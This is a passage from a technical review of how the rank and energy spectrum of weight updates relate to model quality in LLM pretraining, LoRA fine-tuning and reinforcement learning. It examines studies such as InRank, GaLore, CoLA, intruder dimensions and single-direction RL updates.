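| GPT-2 small | 19.3 | 19.6 | 254 of 768 | 124 → 91 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 20.6 | 20.2 | 286 of 1,024 | 354 → 223 million |
| GPT-2 large | 20.9 | 20.4 | 312 of 1,280 | 774 → 445 million |

Lower perplexity is better, so the two larger models did slightly better at low rank. But the unrestricted models did worse at larger sizes, which suggests that they overfitted a small dataset. Limiting capacity can help with overfitting whether or not the natural update is low-rank. In all three models, perplexity rose as the rank fell. For the smallest, it was 19.6 at rank 254, 19.9 at 192 and 20.2 at 152.

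Growing the rank gradually made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the rank from the start at the value InRank had chosen, perplexity was 0.1 to 0.4 higher.

They restricted the rank of only the feed-forward matrices, and the parameter counts in the table confirm that the average rank covers only those. So in these runs they did not test the harder case of attention, where their own spectra showed no clear low-rank pattern.

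The runs also say little about ΔW, because after the first pass the method limits the rank of W instead. Subtracting a full-rank matrix from a low-rank one leaves a high-rank one:

$$\mathrm{rank}(W_T - W_0) \;\ge\; \mathrm{rank}(W_0) - \mathrm{rank}(W_T) = 768 - 254 = 514$$

In the smallest model, a feed-forward matrix of average rank therefore has a cumulative update of rank at least 514. The experiment does show that GPT-2 can work with low-rank feed-forward weights. By random-matrix theory, the merge discarded close to half the energy of the random initial weights, and training recovered from that.

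### Limiting each step or limiting the total

Shivagunde and colleagues compared unrestricted pretraining with five methods that are all called "low-rank" but restrict different things. The table gives validation perplexity on web text for models with 60, 130 and 350 million weights. The rank was 128 for the smallest model and 256 for the other two.

| Method | What it limits | 60M | 130M | 350M |
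|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Nothing | 34.1 | 25.1 | 19.4 |
| GaLore | The rank of each step | 34.9 | 25.6 | 19.9 |
| Fira | Only the optimiser's memory | 31.1 | 23.2 | 17.4 |
| ReLoRA | The rank of the change between two merges | 42.8 | 35.9 | 30.0 |
| SLTrain | The rank of the weights, apart from a sparse part | 35.7 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| CoLA | The rank of the weights | 33.5 | 25.8 | 19.6 |

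GaLore's low-rank subspace can change during training, so the accumulated update can still reach full rank. Fira keeps Adam's running averages in the same compressed form but uses them to scale the full gradient, so even a single step can have full rank. Fira's lower perplexity is therefore not evidence that updates are low-rank.

ReLoRA trains LoRA matrices, periodically merges them into the weights and starts new ones. Each merge adds an update of rank at most r, so the total update after k merges has rank at most kr. ReLoRA did far worse than the other methods compared here, but Shivagunde and colleagues ran it without the usual warm start.

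SLTrain stores each matrix as a sparse matrix plus a low-rank one. CoLA replaces each dense matrix with two thin ones and a nonlinear function between them. CoLA comes closest to testing whether the total can be low-rank, and its perplexity stayed within 3% of the unrestricted model's at every size. But because of the nonlinear function, CoLA isn't simply the original model with low-rank weights.

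Models with similar perplexity can still have very different weights. Shivagunde and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights of models trained with different methods, taken at the same training step. The highest loss on the path was about 2 to 8 above the average loss of the two original models, and this gap grew during training. The unrestricted model with 350 million weights had a loss of about 3 (the logarithm of its perplexity), so even with a gap of 2, the interpolated model predicts text far worse than either original model. The comparison left out CoLA because its nonlinear function prevents its weights from being merged into one dense matrix.

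However, the experiment didn't compare two unrestricted runs with different random starts, which might be just as far apart. Each method also had only one run per size. The barriers therefore don't show that the rank limit caused the separation.

Similarity to the unrestricted model also predicted quality poorly. Averaged over layers, ReLoRA's activations stayed closest to the unrestricted model's, but its perplexity was by far the worst. Fira had the best perplexity, and its activations were among the furthest from the unrestricted model's.

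Perplexity did not fully predict scores on the 11 downstream tasks either. At the two larger sizes, CoLA led in several task categories but was not among the best two on perplexity. Some of these scores are barely above chance, though, such as the smallest unrestricted model's 26.9% on a commonsense test where guessing would give 25%.

### Where LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning

LoRA does limit the rank of the total update, so it is a cleaner test. Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 with full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, after tuning the learning rate for each method. They trained on raw text and on question–answer pairs, and tested the models on programming problems (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

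| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python files, up to 20 billion tokens | – | – | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Programming instructions, 73 million tokens per pass | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematical web text, up to 20 billion tokens | – | – | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Mathematics questions, 103 million tokens per pass | – | 62.4% | 63.4% | 64.2% |

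In instruction tuning, a high enough rank closed nearly the whole gap to full fine-tuning. Rank 64 was almost enough for mathematics but far from enough for code, perhaps because mathematics questions in English are closer to what the model saw in pretraining, as Biderman and colleagues suggest. On Tülu-v2-mix, a mixture of conversations and general tasks, even lower ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

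When training on billions of tokens of raw text, no LoRA rank tested was enough to match full fine-tuning. The best LoRA model on Python files, after 20 billion tokens, did about as well as full fine-tuning after four billion. This fits the same study's finding that the energy rank of full fine-tuning grows with more data. These results don't prove that the missing directions caused the gap, since LoRA also changes how the optimiser moves through the directions that remain.

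Even a rank of 256, applied to all seven matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, gives about 640 million trainable parameters, roughly 9% as many as the full model has.

Full fine-tuning's advantage came with more forgetting. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on three tests of general knowledge and common sense, compared with 61.7% for rank-256 LoRA.

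Reinforcement learning seems to need a much lower rank. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, and attributed this to how little information the training supplies. This summary follows the description in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026).

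A rough count makes the explanation plausible. Ye and colleagues' runs on number puzzles used 32 questions per step with eight answers each. If a reward only marks an answer as right or wrong, it carries at most one bit, so each step supplies at most 256 bits. A rank-one LoRA for a model of this size has about 2.5 million trainable parameters. A supervised example, by contrast, supplies information with every token the model did not already predict.

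### LoRA puts new directions at the top of the weights

LoRA and full fine-tuning can change the weights in different ways even when they reach the same accuracy. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of each matrix before and after training. Among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in the trained matrix, they looked for intruder dimensions, which they define as vectors whose cosine similarity with every pretrained singular vector is below a threshold ε.

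LoRA produced intruders in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, and in the much smaller RoBERTa-base at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, intruders disappeared when LoRA's rank reached 2,048.

A calculation shows why concentration matters. Suppose a pretrained 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a largest singular value of 10, and an update to it has energy 400.

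- If the update has rank one, its only singular value is √400 = 20. The strongest output direction of the sum is then close to the update's own direction u. If u is unrelated to the pretrained directions, its cosine similarity with each of them is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so it is an intruder.
- If 4% of the energy is in the strongest direction, as in the full fine-tuning updates that Altaf measured, the largest singular value is 4. This direction is too weak to displace the strongest pretrained one.
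- If the update is random noise, its largest singular value is only about 0.63. It can barely rotate strong pretrained directions that are well separated.

LoRA's settings also affect the number of intruders. LoRA multiplies its low-rank product by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a chosen constant. Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at every rank when α was fixed at 8, but fewer when α was twice the rank. Higher learning rates produced more intruders.

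They then tested what the intruders do. In each matrix they reduced the strength of the strongest intruder and left everything else alone:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\, \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Scaling an intruder direction by λ leaves the model unchanged at λ = 1 and removes the intruder at λ = 0. In a Llama model trained on mathematics questions with rank-256 LoRA, λ = 0.3 reduced test accuracy by 0.1% and reversed a third of the forgetting. Shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction of similar strength increased forgetting. Across training runs, the number of intruders correlated with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama) but had no significant relation to test accuracy.

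The visible damage from the most prominent new direction in a LoRA-trained matrix is mostly to old abilities, and the new task hardly needs that direction at full strength. This counts against the idea that the strongest directions are the useful ones, but does not completely refute it. A weakened direction still points the same way, so the task may need the direction but not its size.

After a single task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even at equal accuracy. The opposite happened when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged the LoRA update after each one. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and LoRA at every rank forgot more of the earlier tasks than full fine-tuning did.

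### Trimming an update after training

Altaf trimmed the update that turned Qwen3-0.6B from a base model into an assistant, starting from Timber, an edit that Wu and colleagues had proposed. Timber uses the update's entropy effective rank to set how many of its strongest directions to keep, and scales down the rest.

For this model, a cutoff at the effective rank keeps 83% of the directions, which hold 98.9% of the energy. Altaf also tried a cutoff at the stable rank, which keeps roughly the strongest eighth of the directions and 41% of the energy. The table shows the effect on GSM8K, where the unedited model solved about 62% to 63% of problems with a single sampled answer.

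| Edit | Energy left at full strength | Test problems | Change in accuracy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all beyond the effective rank | 98.9% | 300 | +0.5 (−1.3 to +2.3) |
| Remove all beyond the stable rank | 41% | 300 | −4.2 (−6.9 to −1.4) |
| Halve all beyond the effective rank | 98.9% | 1,319 | +0.7 (−0.0 to +1.6) |
| Halve all beyond the stable rank | 41% | 1,319 | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) |
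| Multiply the whole update by about 0.75 | None | 1,319 | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) |

Removing the last 1% of the update's energy had no measurable effect. With 59% removed, the assistant still worked but scored about four points lower, partly because it finished fewer of its answers (91% instead of 97%).

Four points may be a larger loss than it seems, because post-training added only about five points on this test. The base model already solved 59.5% of the problems, and the assistant solved 64.5%. The two models had different prompts, so this gap is only a rough measure of the gain.

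Shrinking the whole update by a quarter worked better than every spectral cutoff. Altaf chose that factor to make the update the same size as halving its tail did. The benefit therefore came from making the update smaller, and using the spectrum to choose which part to shrink did not help.

Altaf repeated the test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions on which Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of five points. Timber's edit changed accuracy by less than a point. This result can't show whether the edit preserves ability, because the unedited model scored 25.9%, and guessing among the four options gives 25%.

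### One direction from reinforcement learning, made five times stronger

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the starting weights from those of models trained with reinforcement learning, kept only the strongest singular direction of each update, and added it back to the starting weights. On average, this recovered over 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance.

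But they did not add the direction at its original strength. They first enlarged it until it was as big as the whole update:

$$\Delta \hat W = \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sigma_1}\; \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

For DAPO, a reinforcement learning method closely related to GRPO, the strongest direction had 19.3% of the update's size and therefore 3.7% of its energy, which is the square of the size. Enlarging the direction to the size of the full update multiplies it about fivefold. Accuracy rose quickly with the strength of the direction and peaked at about 0.7 of the enlarged size, or about 3.6 times the original strength. Ye and colleagues, who used the same procedure, state that the direction would be too small to have an effect without the enlargement.

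The experiment therefore shows that one amplified direction can replace the whole update, but not that this direction produced the gains in the original model, where it was much weaker. Cai and colleagues found that several other strong directions, each amplified on its own, also recovered a good part of the gains. Many directions may push the model towards the same behaviour, so that amplifying one makes up for the loss of the others.

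They also report that supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training a model on another model's answers) do not behave this way. The table shows their results, with size shares converted to energy shares. "Accuracy kept" is the trimmed model's score on a mathematics test divided by the fully trained model's score.

| Training method | Average size of ΔW | Energy in the strongest direction | Accuracy kept, one direction | Accuracy kept, 90% of directions |
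|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 1.3% | 62% | 93% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 1.1% | 56% | 89% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 47% |
| Distillation on fixed answers | 21.24 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 23% |

The larger the update, the more accuracy the model loses. The energy share does not predict the loss, since distillation on fixed answers has a larger share of its energy in its strongest direction than DPO does, yet keeps almost no accuracy. The procedure puts the full size of the update into one direction, which probably just breaks the model when the update is large. Altaf's random updates, which were as large as a real one, broke Qwen3-0.6B in much the same way. The contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning may therefore be mostly a difference in update size.

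The middle rows need another correction, because their scores include what the model could do before training. With DAPO, Qwen3-8B reached 77% of its final mathematics score after 5% of the training. Keeping 62% of the accuracy after DPO could therefore mean that the single direction added nothing, or even lowered accuracy.

Rounding may also have shaped the reinforcement learning update. If the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix typically has a Frobenius norm of 0.01, the average entry changed by about 0.0000024. Cai and colleagues trained in a 16-bit format, and even in FP16 the smallest change that can be stored in a weight of 0.02 is several times larger than that. The spectrum may therefore describe only the few entries that changed.

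Cai and colleagues' method for shortening training, AlphaRL, fits a line through the strongest direction at early checkpoints and extrapolates it to the end of training. After 40% of a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B, extrapolating raised the average score over six benchmarks from 46.3 to 53.3, compared with 53.4 for the full run. The line relates the weights to accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy, so anyone who actually stopped early would have to guess that final accuracy.

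### What the rest of the update is for

Ye and colleagues kept only the enlarged direction in five models and tested them on following instructions, general knowledge and safety questions. In the four models that had gone through only reinforcement learning, nearly every score fell by about 3 to 7 points. The fifth had also gone through supervised training, and most of its scores improved. They conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's other abilities.

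Their own table suggests a different explanation. The reasoning model Qwen2.5-7B-R1, judging by its name, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Model | Following instructions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.7 | 74.6 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 | 74.3 | 52.9 | 77.4 |
| Strongest direction only, enlarged | 74.6 | 71.2 | 49.6 | 73.2 |

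The starting model, which has no update, beats the trimmed one on three of the four tests. It had those abilities before the weak directions existed, so the weak directions can't have been needed to keep them. More likely, the enlarged direction did the damage, and in the real update it was too weak to do so. Training improved the score only on MMLU-Pro, and the single direction kept a bit over half of that gain. Adding the direction at its original strength, or at several strengths in between, would show whether the damage came from enlarging it or from removing the weak directions.

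In another experiment, they replaced the accumulated update with its strongest direction every ten steps of GRPO and continued training from there. The training reward was clearly lower than in ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. They take this as a sign that the other directions mostly help the model fit its training problems. The trimmed models also did worse on safety questions. The evidence is two runs, one with Qwen on number puzzles and one with Llama on GSM8K.

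They also trained a rank-one LoRA with GRPO and compared it with the strongest direction from full training. The overall cosine similarity was near zero, although the output directions agreed somewhat better than the input directions. Reinforcement learning can thus succeed along a single direction, and more than one direction can work.

### How well energy share predicts behaviour

The energy share of a direction limits how much it can matter, but only loosely. If G is the gradient of the loss at the starting weights, a small update changes the loss by approximately

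$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i \sigma_i\, \big(u_i^\top G\, v_i\big)$$

Each direction contributes its strength times its alignment with the gradient. Removing all but the top k directions can change this sum by at most

$$\|G\|\; \|\Delta W\|\, \sqrt{1 - \mathrm{EVR}(k)}$$

where EVR(k) is the share of energy in the directions that remain. The square root makes small shares of energy less negligible than they look. The 1.1% that Altaf removed is 10% of the update's size, and the 59% is 77%. The bound is reached only if the removed part lines up perfectly with the gradient, which a tail full of noise would not do.

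Energy share is therefore a better guide to what can be safely removed than to what is important. Altaf's result at 98.9% fits this. The supervised fine-tuning row in Cai and colleagues' table does not, since removing the weakest tenth of the directions, which should hold very little energy, cut accuracy by more than half. The cause may lie outside the matrices they trimmed. In a side test, Altaf added a real update to the base model but kept the base model's embeddings and prompt format, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 19.9%.

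Among the strong directions, a direction's share of the energy predicts little about how much it matters for the task. A direction with under 4% of the energy can recover all the gains of reinforcement learning if it is scaled up enough, while LoRA's most prominent new directions could lose most of their strength with almost no effect on the task.
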